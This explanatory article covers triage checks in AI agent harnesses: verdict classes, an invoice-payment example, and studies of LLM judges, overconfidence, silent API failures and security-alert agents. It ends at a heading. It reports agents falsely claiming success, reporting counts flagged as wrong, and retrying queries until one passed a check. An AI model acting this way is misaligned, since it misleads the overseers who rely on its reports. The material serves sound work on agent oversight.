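# Triage for autonomous agents: classifying outputs and choosing to proceed, retry, escalate or stop

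## What a triage step does in an agent system

In an AI agent system, triage is a check that runs after the agent produces an output and before anything acts on it. The check sorts the output into one of a few classes, stores the evidence for that choice and selects the next step: carry out the agent's proposal, discard the output, try again, look something up, ask a person, or end the task. A company that lets an agent pay bills or answer customers usually does so to avoid having a person read everything, and triage picks out the cases that a person should still read.

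"Triage" comes from the French *trier*, to sort. Turner and Shah (2024), in *Dominique-Jean Larrey (1766-1842)*, credit Larrey, a surgeon in Napoleon's armies, with founding the modern system. He sorted wounded soldiers by urgency, and the worst cases were treated and evacuated first. The name came later, in the First World War, according to *Implementation of the Canadian Emergency Department Triage and Acuity Scale (CTAS)*, a study of an urgent care centre in Saudi Arabia. Crowded emergency departments then adopted the practice.

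Computer security borrowed the word for much the same reason. Security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's systems for attacks, often receive tens of thousands of alerts a day. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2025) note in *CORTEX* that only a small fraction are real attacks, though the estimates they cite for the share of false alarms range from 40 percent to nearly 99 percent. The word then passed from security to agents. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) uses it for ranking an agent's detected failures by severity, probability and exposure, so that people deal with the worst ones first. Triaging an agent's outputs one at a time is slightly different from hospital triage, because it determines whether to act at all rather than mostly who is treated first.

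### Models, tool calls and harnesses

A language model takes in text and produces text. On its own, it keeps no memory between calls and runs no loop (Hugging Face, *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right*, 2026). An agent is a language model that works on a task over several steps by calling tools. A tool is any operation the surrounding program offers the model, such as a database search or a bank transfer.

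When a model calls a tool, it only requests an operation. It "never runs anything on its own", according to *How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for developers who build on its Claude models. The program sends the model a message with a list of tools and the inputs each one takes. The model replies with a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments. The program runs the operation and sends back the result, along with the whole conversation so far. This repeats until the model returns something other than a tool request, which is normally its final answer but may also be a refusal or a reply that hit a length limit.

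Triage is possible because ordinary code runs between the request and the operation. The builder can't always add code there, though. For some tools, including web search, Anthropic's servers run the operation and have usually finished by the time the application receives the response. The builder can still inspect the result, but it is too late to hold the call.

The harness is the ordinary code around the model that runs its tool calls and can hold back, repeat or block them. People use the word loosely. Anthropic counts the tools, the context management and the execution environment as the harness of its coding agent Claude Code, while Hugging Face's glossary reserves the term for the layer that runs the loop and gives the instructions and tool descriptions a separate name, scaffolding. de Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, proposes a stricter test with four conditions.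 A harness must

- run a loop of reasoning, action and observation;
- give the model an interface to an outside environment;
- manage what enters and leaves the model's context, the text it has in front of it at each step;
- include at least one control mechanism that does not depend on the model's obedience.

The last condition is the one that bears on triage. A prompt telling the model to double-check every invoice would not meet it, because the model may ignore the instruction, but code that refuses to release a payment without a valid order number would. De Macedo's motivating case is an agent that runs into an obstacle and reports a success that never happened, which instructions do not reliably prevent. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes a harness as controlling, among other things, when validation runs, how the system recovers from failures and when execution may stop,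 which is close to what a triage step does. A triage step may call a second language model for an opinion, but code should enforce the outcome.

### Where the check goes

Triage can apply to a tool result the agent relies on, an action it proposes, or a final answer, and each passes through the harness at a different moment. Anthropic's *Intercept and control agent behavior with hooks* describes one way to check them, using hooks, which are functions that the developer writes and the harness runs at fixed points. One hook runs after the model requests a tool but before the tool runs, and it returns allow, deny, ask or defer, with a reason. If several hooks return different decisions, the order of precedence is deny, defer, ask, then allow. Another hook runs when a tool result comes back and can replace that result before the model reads it. A third runs when the agent marks a task as completed,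 and Anthropic suggests using it to require passing tests before the task closes.

The same documentation describes an option to run a hook asynchronously, so that the agent continues without waiting for it. An asynchronous hook can write a log but cannot block or change anything, so a triage step built this way would only record what had already happened.

Checking every output with equal care would be slow, so a builder has to choose which ones to check most carefully. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends starting from the decision that turns proposed work into an external effect, such as merging code, changing data or contacting a customer, and naming the person or role who owns that decision. Without an owner, nobody is responsible for resolving an escalation. Earlier outputs still need some checking because later steps build on them and some are silent failures, which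 look successful but do not answer the request.

### Four verdicts, six next steps

The class that triage gives an output is its verdict, and what the system does afterwards is the next step. The usual connections are these:

| Verdict | Meaning | Usual next step |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | The output says nothing useful about the task | Discard it, or retry if the task still needs the step |
| Needs more data | The output bears on the task, but the evidence is too thin to judge it | Gather data |
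| Needs a human | The decision calls for a person's judgement or authority | Escalate |
| Safe to proceed | The checks support acting on the output | Proceed |
| Any of the four | Going on would be unsafe or pointless | Stop |

Noise covers temporary network errors, duplicates and irrelevant alerts. *HESP* (2026), a study of security-alert agents that run on small local models, includes such noise in its simulated web service, with a 15 percent rate of transient 503 errors, which mean that a server is temporarily unavailable. Such an error doesn't indicate whether an attack is under way.

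An attempt is one execution of a step, and a retry is another attempt at the same step. Escalating means passing the decision to a person and waiting for their answer; sending a notification and carrying on doesn't count. Stopping means ending work on the task, leaving the system in a safe state and recording why the work ended. Whatever the verdict, triage attaches a record of the checks it ran, their results, the attempts made and the rule it applied as evidence.

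### One invoice, start to finish

The running example is a fictional company whose agent matches 1,000 supplier invoices a day to purchase orders, the company's records of what it agreed to buy, and pays them. Human review costs 8 dollars per invoice, and a wrong payment costs 200 dollars. The agent is right with probability 0.99 on each of 700 invoices, 0.95 on each of another 200, and 0.70 on each of the remaining 100.

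Suppose one of these invoices is for forty office chairs. The agent calls a tool to fetch the purchase order, but the database times out. The timeout gives no information about the order, so the triage step classifies it as noise. The agent still needs the order, so the harness retries, and the second attempt succeeds. The harness logs both attempts because an unrecorded retry would make any later audit unreliable.

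The order and the invoice both list forty chairs at the same price, and the agent proposes to pay. But nothing it has fetched shows that the chairs arrived. The triage step classifies the proposal as "needs more data", and the agent then checks the warehouse records, which confirm the delivery.

The agent proposes the payment again. This time a check finds that the bank account on the invoice differs from the one on file for the supplier. The supplier may have changed banks, or someone may be impersonating it, and the company's records can't show which, so the verdict is "needs a human". The harness holds the payment while a clerk calls the supplier on a number the company already had, confirms the new account and updates the file.

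The checks now agree, so the verdict is "safe to proceed" and the payment goes out. If the clerk had found fraud, the next step would have been to stop, which means cancelling the proposed payment, leaving the invoice marked as unpaid and recording the reason.

The following morning the supplier's system emails the same invoice a second time. The duplicate is noise, and the harness discards it.

### Why the verdict is separate from the next step

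The chairs invoice received the verdict "noise" twice, and the harness retried in one case and discarded in the other. A verdict describes the output, but the next step also depends on other facts, chiefly how many attempts the system has already used, what resources each option requires and whether anyone can undo the action.

The number of attempts already made is the simplest case. *AGENTREL07-BP02 Enable automatic recovery from agent execution failures*, guidance from Amazon Web Services (AWS), recommends classifying a failure before choosing a remedy. Throttling and brief outages are worth a retry, but a permission denial or an invalid input will fail the same way every time. Once the system has exhausted its retries, even a retryable failure goes to a fallback or to human review. The fifth database timeout may therefore need a different response from the first, even though its classification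 is the same.

The time and effort needed to get missing data also matter. If the missing delivery record is one query away, the label "needs more data" should lead to the query. If the only way to get the record is to ask the supplier for a signed copy and wait a week, it may be better to have a clerk make a judgement now, though comparing the two options takes a calculation.

Reversibility can override a favourable verdict. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* sorts actions into three tiers: low-risk, reversible actions run autonomously, medium-risk actions run while an operator is notified, and high-risk or irreversible actions wait for explicit approval. Under this policy, a payment can pass every check, be classified as safe to proceed, and still go to a person because of its size. Reversibility also limits when an agent can retry after noise.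 Repeating a lookup that timed out does no harm, but if the payment call times out, the bank may already have sent the money, and a blind retry could pay the supplier twice. The better next step is to gather data by checking the account.

Storing the verdict and the next step as separate fields also helps when someone reviews the log later. If the log holds only the word "escalated", a reviewer can't tell whether the output was doubtful or whether a company rule sends every large payment to a clerk. Doubtful output calls for better checks, while the rule may need loosening. Anthropic's hooks return only a next step and a free-text reason, so a builder who wants the verdict has to put it in the reason or log it separately. In a very small system, where each verdict leads to exactly one step and always will, separate fields add little.

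### Other label sets

The four-verdict scheme comes from engineering practice and is not a standard. Practitioners list different next steps. The software library triage, according to its *known limitations*, routes a classified failure to steps that include retry, replan, rollback, resume and escalate. The Agentic Stack's newsletter post *The Incident Triage Agent* lists escalate, monitor, gather more data, open an incident, or ask for human confirmation.

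Research papers use different labels again, and the choice affects how a system handles cases with too little evidence. Wei and colleagues' system classifies security alerts as actionable or non-actionable. It splits the non-actionable ones into suspicious but expected behaviour, false alarms from a flawed rule, false alarms from bad data, and undetermined (insufficient evidence). The system therefore groups unresolved alerts with harmless ones, though it partly offsets this by making the whole alert actionable if any of its investigations escalates. In the *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), an agent with too little evidence instead declares that it is abstaining, which opens an escalation to a person. The declaration includes a category such as insufficient evidence, policy conflict or authority boundary. This scheme relies on the agent to notice its own difficulty, which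 de Macedo's fourth condition is meant to avoid.

In *Don't Start What You Can't Finish*, Unlu (2026) labels the request before the agent begins, instead of labeling the output. For example, an agent might have a table of gross and net quarterly revenue that ends at the third quarter. A request for net revenue in the second quarter is Complete, and the agent should answer. A request that says only "revenue" is Clarifiable, and the agent should ask which figure is meant. A request to change a cell in a spreadsheet that the agent cannot open is Support-Blocked, and the agent should request access. A request for fourth-quarter revenue is Unsupported-Now if the rules forbid other sources, and the agent should abstain. Each state can have a single correct action because Unlu scores only the first move, before any attempts or costs have built up.

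Unlu also tried removing the label for requesting access, along with the check behind it. The model then filed all eight Support-Blocked requests under abstain. It was bound to get them wrong without the right label, but abstaining also meant giving up on tasks that one granted permission would have rescued. The test is more an illustration than a measurement, because it used only 32 requests and a single model, in a session that also contained the correct labels. The four verdicts have a similar weakness. A missing permission and a suspicious bank account are both classified as needs a human, and only the evidence record shows that one is a matter for an administrator and the other for an accounts clerk.

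## Checking an output before judging it

A verdict on an output needs evidence, and some kinds of evidence are much better than others. The strongest is an exact rule, a condition that every correct result must satisfy, because a result that breaks it must contain an error. A rule learned from past clean results is weaker, since a new result can break the pattern and still be right. Another model's opinion of the output is weaker still, and the agent's own stated confidence is the weakest. A builder will often combine several of these checks, but the ranking matters when the checks disagree and when the builder chooses which ones may block an output.

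### Exact rules

Invoices already have exact rules to check against. Peppol, an international network for electronic invoices, publishes formulas for the totals. The total without VAT is the sum of the lines' net amounts, minus any discounts and plus any charges that apply to the whole invoice. The total with VAT is that amount plus the VAT. If forty office chairs cost 100 each and VAT is 25 percent, the total is 4,000 without VAT, the VAT is 1,000, and the total with VAT is 5,000. If an agent reads the last figure off a scan as 5,600, the three numbers can't all be right. Peppol flags a breach of this second formula, rule *BR-CO-15*, as "fatal".

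The check has to follow the rule exactly, including the rounding. Peppol's formula applies the VAT rate to the sum of all lines in the same tax category. Three lines of 10.10 at 25 percent carry VAT of 7.58 (30.30 × 0.25 = 7.575, rounded up). Code that rounds the VAT on each line before adding gets 7.59 (3 × 2.53) and would reject a correct invoice over one cent.

Passing an exact rule proves much less than failing one. The chairs invoice with the changed bank account adds up perfectly.

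### Learned rules

Suppose every past invoice from the chair supplier was in euros and the new one is in dollars. That's unusual enough to look into, but the supplier may have opened an American office.

Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) built rules like this automatically in *Outcome Monitors*. Their program reads tool results from runs without faults and keeps any pattern that held every time, such as a number that was always positive, a field that took only a few values, or one date that never came after another. Three positive samples are enough for it to conclude that a number is always positive, so the first credit note could set off a false alarm.

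On difficult tasks from ToolMaze, a benchmark of multi-step tool use with planted faults, these rules flagged 79.6 percent of the faults and only 1.39 percent of clean results. Panthi and Abdelfattah then tested the rules on faults that were written without sight of them and modelled on a published catalogue of real incidents, and detection fell to about 46 percent. In one model's runs, the rules caught 25 of 30 violations in structured values, such as numbers, but only 6 of 27 in plausible text. Learned rules are good at catching the kinds of fault their patterns can express, but a builder shouldn't expect the benchmark's detection rate on other kinds.

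### Another model's opinion

A language model that grades another model's work is usually called an LLM judge. For the chairs invoice, a judge would read the invoice, the purchase order and the agent's explanation, then assess whether the payment looks right. Judges are popular because they work on any output without anyone having to write a rule, but their weakness is that they mostly read what the agent wrote.

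*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) tested how well judge models detect false success, where an agent claims to have finished a task but the database shows otherwise. The study tried five judge models with five prompts each on customer-service conversations, and also gave judges the full task specification. No setup scored above 0.65 on AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad case looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing scores 0.5. The judges took confident closing language as a sign of completion, but agents also write this way when they falsely claim success. A simple classifier trained on word frequencies reached 0.83 on tasks it had not seen.

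Judges tend to make the same mistakes, which limits the benefit of adding more. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 92 errors that one judge made on a set of health questions. Three other LLM judges repeated the wrong verdict 55.8 percent of the time, compared with the 27.5 percent expected if errors were independent.

A check helps triage only if the code that chooses the next step reads its result. Sometimes the judge notices a problem and nothing happens. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) compared a deployed food-ordering agent's automatic quality gate with a full human review. The gate caught 2 of 9 recurring problems in one batch and none of 23 confirmed defects in another. The judge had noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, but the gate never read the notes. It failed a conversation only when the agent crashed, gave no response or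 broke a hard-coded assertion. This is a small study of one product, but the mistake is easy to make.

### The agent's own confidence

The easiest check is to ask the invoice agent how likely it is that the payment is right, but an answer such as 95 percent may be far too high. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models estimate the chance that a finished code change was correct, each judging work by an agent built on the same model. The average estimates were 73, 77 and 61 percent, while the true success rates were 35, 22 and 27 percent, respectively.

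The wording of the review prompt affects the estimate. When Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewing agent to look for bugs before giving its estimate, the share of failed changes it rated at 70 percent or higher fell from 72 to 45 percent. In one case, an ordinary reviewer gave a one-line fix 85 percent, while one told to look for bugs found that a later function would still leave out the new field and gave the fix 25 percent. For one of the three models, though, the new prompt lowered estimates about equally for good and bad changes, so the model became more pessimistic but no better at telling them apart.

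*Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) reports a similar weakness in data analysis. A supervising agent's confidence correlated only moderately with how a result compared with repeated runs (rank correlation 0.34), and the correlation fell to 0.18 when the data contained no real effect. Stated confidence can still be useful after calibration against observed results, but an agent shouldn't release a payment based on an uncalibrated figure.

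### When a failed request looks successful

An exact rule is most valuable when nothing else shows that something went wrong. Agents get much of their information through APIs, which let one program request data from another. A timeout is easy to spot, but an API can also fail silently by ignoring part of a request and returning a well-formed answer with HTTP status 200, the code for success.

*SilentProbe* (Li, Guo et al., 2026) gives an example from a commercial people-search service. A search for people with seniority "vp" in companies of a certain size returned 28,417 records. The same search with "vice_president" returned zero records and no error. Writing the company size as "51-200" instead of "51,200" returned 160,884 records, exactly the number the service returns with no size filter. An empty result might make a careful reader suspicious, but the large one is harder to catch because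 it looks plausible.

Researchers sent 219 altered requests to services from 27 vendors. When the API's machine-readable description listed the permitted values or format, all 111 bad values produced a proper error, but when the constraint appeared only in a sentence for human readers, 44 of 61 bad values failed silently. Twelve models then used these services for ordinary tasks, detecting 12 percent of the silent failures and repairing none. Several of the researchers work for Monid, the company whose platform supplied the services, so the sample isn't random.

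Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, found the same problem in free public research databases. They probed 15 APIs with plausible mistakes:

- Ten ignored a misnamed filter and returned the unfiltered count. The chemistry database ChEMBL returned 2,921,148 records where the right answer was 4,225, which is 691 times too many.
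- Three dropped a correctly named filter when its value contained a typo, such as a bad date.
- Six of the 14 they could test for page size returned fewer records than requested, without an error.

Eleven of the 15 failed silently in at least one of these ways. The probes show that such failures can happen, but they don't measure how often agents run into them in normal use.

### The count identity

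Dip and colleagues built SilentGuard, a system in which the harness tests each result with extra queries. Its main check verifies counts by confirming that the number of records that match a condition plus the number that fail it equals the total.

Suppose a supplier has 12 invoices on file, 5 of them open, and the agent queries the database for the number of open ones. The harness adds two queries, one for the number that are not open and one for the total. The answers are 5, 7 and 12, and since 5 + 7 = 12, the count passes. If the database ignores the status filter, all three queries return 12. The count then fails because 12 + 12 is not 12, which shows that the database has not applied the filters correctly.

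In symbols, if N is the count that the API returns and A and B are conditions, then

N(A and B) + N(A and not B) = N(A).

SilentGuard repeats the test for every condition, at two extra queries each, because splitting on only one can miss a fault. Suppose the database holds 50 invoices from all suppliers, 20 of them open, and this time it ignores the supplier filter. It returns 20 for the supplier's open invoices, 30 for the supplier's other invoices and 50 for the supplier's total. These add up, although the right answer is still 5. Splitting on the supplier exposes the fault, because the database returns 20 for this supplier's open invoices, 20 for everyone else's and 20 for all open invoices, and 20 plus 20 isn't 20.

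Other operations have exact checks too. Every record in a filtered list must meet the filter, and no record may appear twice. Every parameter in a request must appear in the API's published list. If changing a filter's value never changes the count, the API is probably ignoring the filter. This value-swap test caught 26 of the 28 ignored filter names in the survey. Dip and colleagues read the documentation of 13 public APIs and judged that 61 of 84 operations allow an exact check besides the parameter-list check. Searches nearly always allow one, but looking up a single record by its identifier usually doesn't.

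The identity is exact only under some assumptions. An invoice with a blank status may count as neither open nor not open, which would break the identity on a healthy database. Totals that change between queries, or that the API only estimates, can also break it. The identity held on all 25 live queries that Dip and colleagues tried, but that is a small sample.

### Release, withhold or warn

SilentGuard releases a result that passes every check. If a result fails, the harness repeats the call once and releases the new result if it passes. If the second result also fails, the next step depends on how likely the failed check is to raise a false alarm. SilentGuard estimates this chance as 1/(*n* + 2) for a learned rule that held on *n* clean examples, and assumes it is zero for an exact rule. The harness withholds the value if the chance is 1 percent or lower, and otherwise shows it with a warning.

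A learned rule would need at least 98 clean examples before it could block an output. No rule in the experiments had more than 52, so only the exact rules blocked outputs, while the learned rules issued warnings.

When the harness withholds a failed count, the agent sees only a note that the count failed a consistency check twice. It can then write a different query or answer that the count cannot be determined. If it answers with an unchecked count anyway, the harness rejects the answer up to twice and then gives "cannot be determined" itself. The agent also can't get around the check by asking an easier question, because a count is valid only if its query had at least as many conditions as any other query in the run.

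### Evidence, permission and enforcement

The main experiment had 36 tasks, each asking how many of 400 made-up catalogue records match two or three conditions. The catalogue returned only the count, so the agent could not check it by reading the records. Dip and colleagues planted six types of silent fault, such as dropping the last filter or treating "and" as "or". Each fault repeated on every call. Seven open-weight models did every task twice under each fault, and also with no fault.

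| What the harness does | Wrong answers under faults | Lowest and highest model | Correct answers without faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.0% | 32–87% | 84.9% |
| Warns the agent | 70.1% | 19–87% | 86.3% |
| Warns, and the prompt permits "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 0–59% | 83.5% |
| Withholds the value (SilentGuard) | 1.7% | 0–4% | 84.9% |

The warning had a surprisingly small effect. Most of the agents reported the number even though they had good evidence that it was wrong. They had noticed the warning. In a run with an earlier version of the check, their stated confidence fell from 1.00 on clean tasks to 0.43 after a warning, and 40 percent of the wrong answers mentioned the warning.

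Permission to abstain made a large difference, which suggests that many of the models treated giving a number as part of the task. But permission had no effect on its own. When a prompt told agents to be careful and allowed "cannot be determined", but there was no check, 73.3 percent of answers were wrong.

To separate the effects of evidence and enforcement, Dip and colleagues tested one LLM judge with and without the results of the extra queries, and had the harness either pass on its verdict as advice or block on it. Without the query results, 71.7 percent of answers were wrong when the verdict was advice and 70.8 percent when the harness blocked, because blocking doesn't help when the judge can't tell which results are bad. With the query results, 71.2 percent were still wrong when the verdict was advice, because agents reported the flagged count in 77.4 percent of flagged runs. Wrong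 answers fell to 6.1 percent only when the judge had the query results and the harness blocked on its verdict.

The harness has to hide a count that fails its check from the agent, as well as reject it. In a variant where the harness accepted only counts that passed but left the failed one visible, 8.8 percent of answers were wrong. Agents often tried new queries until one passed, then reported that count even though it answered a different question.

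Newer models also need this protection. Without a guard, three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gave wrong counts in 59 to 89 percent of faulted runs, with Sol the highest. With SilentGuard, none exceeded 1.4 percent. A warning plus permission lowered the rate to 2.3 percent for Sol, but only to 35.9 and 45.1 percent for the other two. The researchers ran these tests on an internal platform at Genentech, their employer, which doesn't allow them to release the logs.

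### What SilentGuard cannot do

SilentGuard prevents wrong answers mostly by declining to answer. Under the planted faults, it answered "cannot be determined" 95.8 percent of the time, and correct answers fell from 16.4 to 2.4 percent. That is reasonable when the API can't supply the right number, but someone still has to find it. The tradeoff depends on how common faults are. If a quarter of runs are faulty, an unguarded agent answers 90 percent of tasks and gets 24.6 percent of those answers wrong, while SilentGuard answers 67 percent and gets 3.3 percent wrong.

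Dip and colleagues also tried having the harness repair counts by another route. Repair gave the correct answer 57.3 percent of the time on the faults they had designed it for. They then wrote six new fault types and ran 216 tasks through the harness without a model. The harness marked 49 wrong counts as verified after repair, and a user could not have identified them.

The count identity missed some of the same new faults. Wrong answers fell only from 61.1 to 24.5 percent, and all the remaining errors came from faults that keep the identity true. Suppose that of the supplier's 7 invoices that are not open, 4 have the status "paid" and 3 have "paid-late". The correct count for "paid" is 4, but a database that matches only the beginning of a word returns 7, and it returns 5 for everything else. The two counts still add up to the expected total of 12.

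Results on real APIs were also weaker. Agents used nine public APIs with documentation in which one filter name was wrong. Checking reduced wrong answers from 89.8 to 21.3 percent. Correct answers rose from 3.5 to 69.5 percent, because an agent that learns of the bad name can often fix its query. Almost all of the improvement came from the simple comparison with the published parameter list, which left 21.0 percent of answers wrong when used alone. That comparison does not catch a badly formatted value for a valid parameter.

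### Why a fallible check floods reviewers

The judge given the results of the extra queries flagged 82.4 percent of faulted runs and 13.9 percent of clean ones. Because most runs are clean, false alarms can outnumber real faults among the flagged runs. Out of 1,000 runs with a 5 percent fault rate, 50 are faulty, and the judge flags about 41 of them along with about 132 of the 950 clean runs. A reviewer gets about 173 cases, of which only 24 percent are faulty, and about 9 faulty runs go unflagged.

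The general formula for the share of flags that are real is

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*),

where *p* is the fault rate, *d* the share of faulty runs that the check flags, and *f* the share of clean runs that it flags. At a fault rate of 25 percent, about two thirds of this judge's flags would be real. At 1 percent, it would be about 6 percent. A judge can therefore look good on a benchmark full of faults and be a nuisance in production.

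The fictional invoice agent makes about 47 mistakes per 1,000 invoices (7 + 10 + 30 across its three groups), close to the 5 percent case. If a judge did as well on invoices as this one did on counts, reviewing the false alarms alone would cost over 1,000 dollars a day.

Lowering the false-alarm rate usually helps more than catching a few more faults. At the rates Panthi and Abdelfattah measured for learned rules on ToolMaze, checking 1,000 results with 50 faults would produce about 40 correct flags and 13 false ones. The count identity raised no false alarms on clean results in the planted-fault tests. The judge flagged 13.9 percent of clean runs even though its input included the output of that same check. When an exact check is available, code should read its result directly.

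### When no exact check exists

Creating one is worth trying first. Li and colleagues worked with a field whose documentation gave only examples of the permitted values, and they added the full list to the machine-readable description. Failures fell from 88 of 88 attempts to 0 of 89. The invoice company could similarly ask suppliers for structured electronic invoices, so that code can apply Peppol's formulas without relying on an agent to read a scan.

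Checking against a second source can also help, because an API's own answers cannot reveal that it is consistently wrong. For example, the warehouse can confirm that forty chairs arrived even if the invoice database is wrong. Advani found that false successes made up 45 to 48 percent of failures in two customer-service settings, but only 3 percent in a third, where a simulated user could independently verify the state of the system. The settings differed in other ways, so independent verification may not explain the whole gap.

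If only learned rules are available, the harness should usually warn the agent and offer it another way to get the information. Panthi and Abdelfattah's warnings raised task completion on ToolMaze from 10.9 to 28.1 percent across four models, but warnings that didn't list alternative tools did no better than no warnings. In Dip and colleagues' count tasks, naming other tools similarly reduced wrong answers to 37.2 percent. Blocking on learned rules was no better than warning on ToolMaze, where task success was 32.1 percent with blocking and 33.5 percent with warnings.

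For the remaining outputs, such as the tone of a letter to a supplier, a model's opinion is the only evidence. A model judge is better at choosing which of these cases a person should read first than at approving them. A small trained classifier may choose better where past cases with known outcomes exist. Advani's classifier found four to eight times as many false successes as the best judge when both flagged the same number of cases.

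The builder must also remeasure the judge's error rates whenever the agent changes. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) reports that three LLM judges accepted a larger share of failed work from more capable agents, with rank correlations between 0.85 and 0.90. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) recommends auditing a random sample with known selection probabilities, because a judge's error rates on one agent may not hold for another. The sample has to include outputs that the judge approved, or the audit can't find the failures the judge missed.

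## Sorting outputs into four verdicts

Once the checks have run, the triage step has to turn their results into a verdict. A simple procedure is to ask four questions in a fixed order and stop at the first one that settles the matter:

1. Does the output bear on the task? If not, it is noise.
2. Is a fact missing that the agent can fetch? If so, the output needs more data.
3. Is an intention, a permission or a judgement missing that only a person can supply? If so, the output needs a human.
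4. Do the checks pass, and is the action within the agent's authority? If both are true, the output is safe to proceed. If either is false, it needs a human.

Authority means what someone has allowed the agent to do in this task, which may be much less than its passwords and keys make possible.

The third question covers several kinds of gap. The agent may not know what someone intended, as when an invoice could match either of two open orders and only the person who ordered the goods knows which. It may lack a permission, as when its account can't open the supplier's file. Or someone may have to judge whether a change to the supplier's bank details is genuine.

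Each verdict needs its own kind of evidence, and the harness can reject a verdict that arrives without it:

| Verdict | What the evidence record must contain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | A positive reason why the output doesn't matter | The number and payment date of the invoice that this one duplicates |
| Needs more data | The missing fact and the tool that can supply it | Whether the chairs arrived, from the warehouse records |
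| Needs a human | The open question and who can answer it | Whether the new bank account is genuine, for an accounts clerk |
| Safe to proceed | The checks that passed and the rule that permits the action | Matching order, delivery and account, and a payment below the agent's limit |

The order of the questions matters when more than one thing is missing. If the chairs invoice lacks a delivery record and also shows a new bank account, the agent should look up the delivery first. The clerk then gets the case once, with the delivery question settled, and will be more suspicious if the warehouse never received any chairs. If a lookup would cost more than a person's answer, the agent should ask the person first.

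Unlu's checklist for requests that an agent hasn't started on uses a different order. It covers the user's intention first, then tools and permissions, then evidence, then time and resources, and the first shortfall determines the action. Starting with the intention makes sense at that stage, because an agent that doesn't know which figure the user means can't know what to fetch. By the time there is an output to judge, the request is usually clear. Unlu's results can't show which order works better, though, because each blocked request in the test lacks exactly one thing.

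### Why noise needs positive grounds

A reviewer can correct a wrong escalation in a few minutes, but a wrong dismissal usually goes uncorrected because nobody looks at the output again unless the builder samples dismissed cases. The triage step should therefore dismiss an output as noise only when it has found evidence for that verdict, not just because a search found nothing.

Suppose a supplier sends a reminder about an unpaid invoice. The agent searches for the invoice number, gets no results and discards the reminder as spam. But the supplier wrote the number with a hyphen and the database stores it without one, so the empty result showed only that nothing matched the number as the agent searched for it.

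Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) found in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* that agents often make this mistake. The researchers replayed four days of recorded network activity, including a multi-stage attack, through a live security monitoring system. Each agent started from a single alert, chose its own searches, and ended by dismissing the alert or escalating it to an analyst. The attack had caused 225 of the 1,247 alerts. The researchers compared five common ways of organising an agent, all using GPT-4.1 and the same search tools. The best of the five dismissed 40.4 percent of the attack alerts, and the worst 70.2 percent.

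Empty searches accounted for many of these misses. Across all five, 211 of the 602 wrong dismissals came after investigations that retrieved nothing. One of the five, ReAct, chooses each search after reading the result of the last. It dismissed 98.6 percent of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, compared with 30.3 percent when at least one did.

This habit is easy to overlook because most alerts are harmless. Of the 1,148 dismissals that followed entirely empty searches, 937 (about 82 percent) were correct. But nearly all the harm is in the few alerts that matter, so a builder who looked only at that figure might wrongly treat an empty search as decent evidence that an alert is harmless.

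The agents also didn't investigate more thoroughly before dismissing an alert than before escalating it, and four of the five retrieved fewer records before dismissing. Asking an agent to review its own decision within the same conversation introduced more errors than it fixed. One self-reviewing design corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 correct ones to wrong ones, while another corrected 25 and made 132 wrong. In the first design, the agent made 74 of the 95 changes without retrieving any new record, so it had mostly reinterpreted what it already had.

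### Stricter evidence for dismissal

Tsegai and colleagues then built a system, AIDA, that sets different evidence requirements for the two decisions. It works in rounds:

- A model plans searches, and ordinary code runs them. The code logs a search that found nothing differently from a search that failed to run.
- The model commits to a proposed decision and cites the log entries that support it.
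- A second model call, which sees the evidence but not the first model's reasoning, challenges the proposal.
- A third call, the judge, decides. It may escalate only on concrete evidence of an attack, and may dismiss only on evidence of a harmless explanation or after a sufficiently complete search. If important evidence is missing, it orders another round and names what to look for, up to a limit of three rounds.

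In one case, the first model proposed escalation with 95 percent confidence after seven successful logins to one email account within three minutes. The challenger's counterargument was that all seven came from the same internal address, that there were no failed attempts, and that a mail program reconnecting would look the same. The judge dismissed the alert. The system had retrieved the account's history for the surrounding period, which supported this decision because it showed no sign of an attack.

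AIDA dismissed only 7 of the 225 attack alerts, or 3.1 percent. It sent 230 alerts to analysts, of which 218 were real. Each alert cost about 11 cents, compared with about 2 cents for the simplest of the five earlier designs.

The judge contributed less to this than the design suggests. It correctly overturned 31 proposals, but all 31 were proposals to escalate harmless alerts, so it never caught an attack that the first model had dismissed. It also never ordered a second round when the system ran on GPT-4.1. The fall in missed attacks must therefore have come from the first model's investigation, where the system already treats an empty search as an unresolved gap. AIDA averaged 4.79 tool calls before a dismissal and 2.27 before an escalation.

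This suggests that a builder can get much of the benefit using far fewer tokens. On a subset of 300 alerts, the first model alone scored 0.917 on F1, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of escalations that are real. The full system scored 0.952, a difference that could be chance, and used more than five times as many tokens. Extra rounds don't reliably help. With one open-weight model, GPT-OSS 120B, continuing corrected seven wrong proposals and made no correct ones wrong, but with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, it corrected 18 and made 33 correct ones wrong.

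The benchmark also has an important weakness, because two detection rules for web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A filter that escalated everything from those two rules would have beaten AIDA, with five misses and no false alarms. Tsegai and colleagues had also tuned AIDA's instructions on 170 other alerts from the same scenario. A second scenario, with rarer and more varied attacks, is therefore a better test. There AIDA caught 19 of 20 attack alerts, with two false alarms. For the one it missed, the first model searched for a web address that appeared only once in the logs, found only the original alert, and proposed dismissal. The other two roles agreed, since neither could run its own search.

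### Reasons for dismissal

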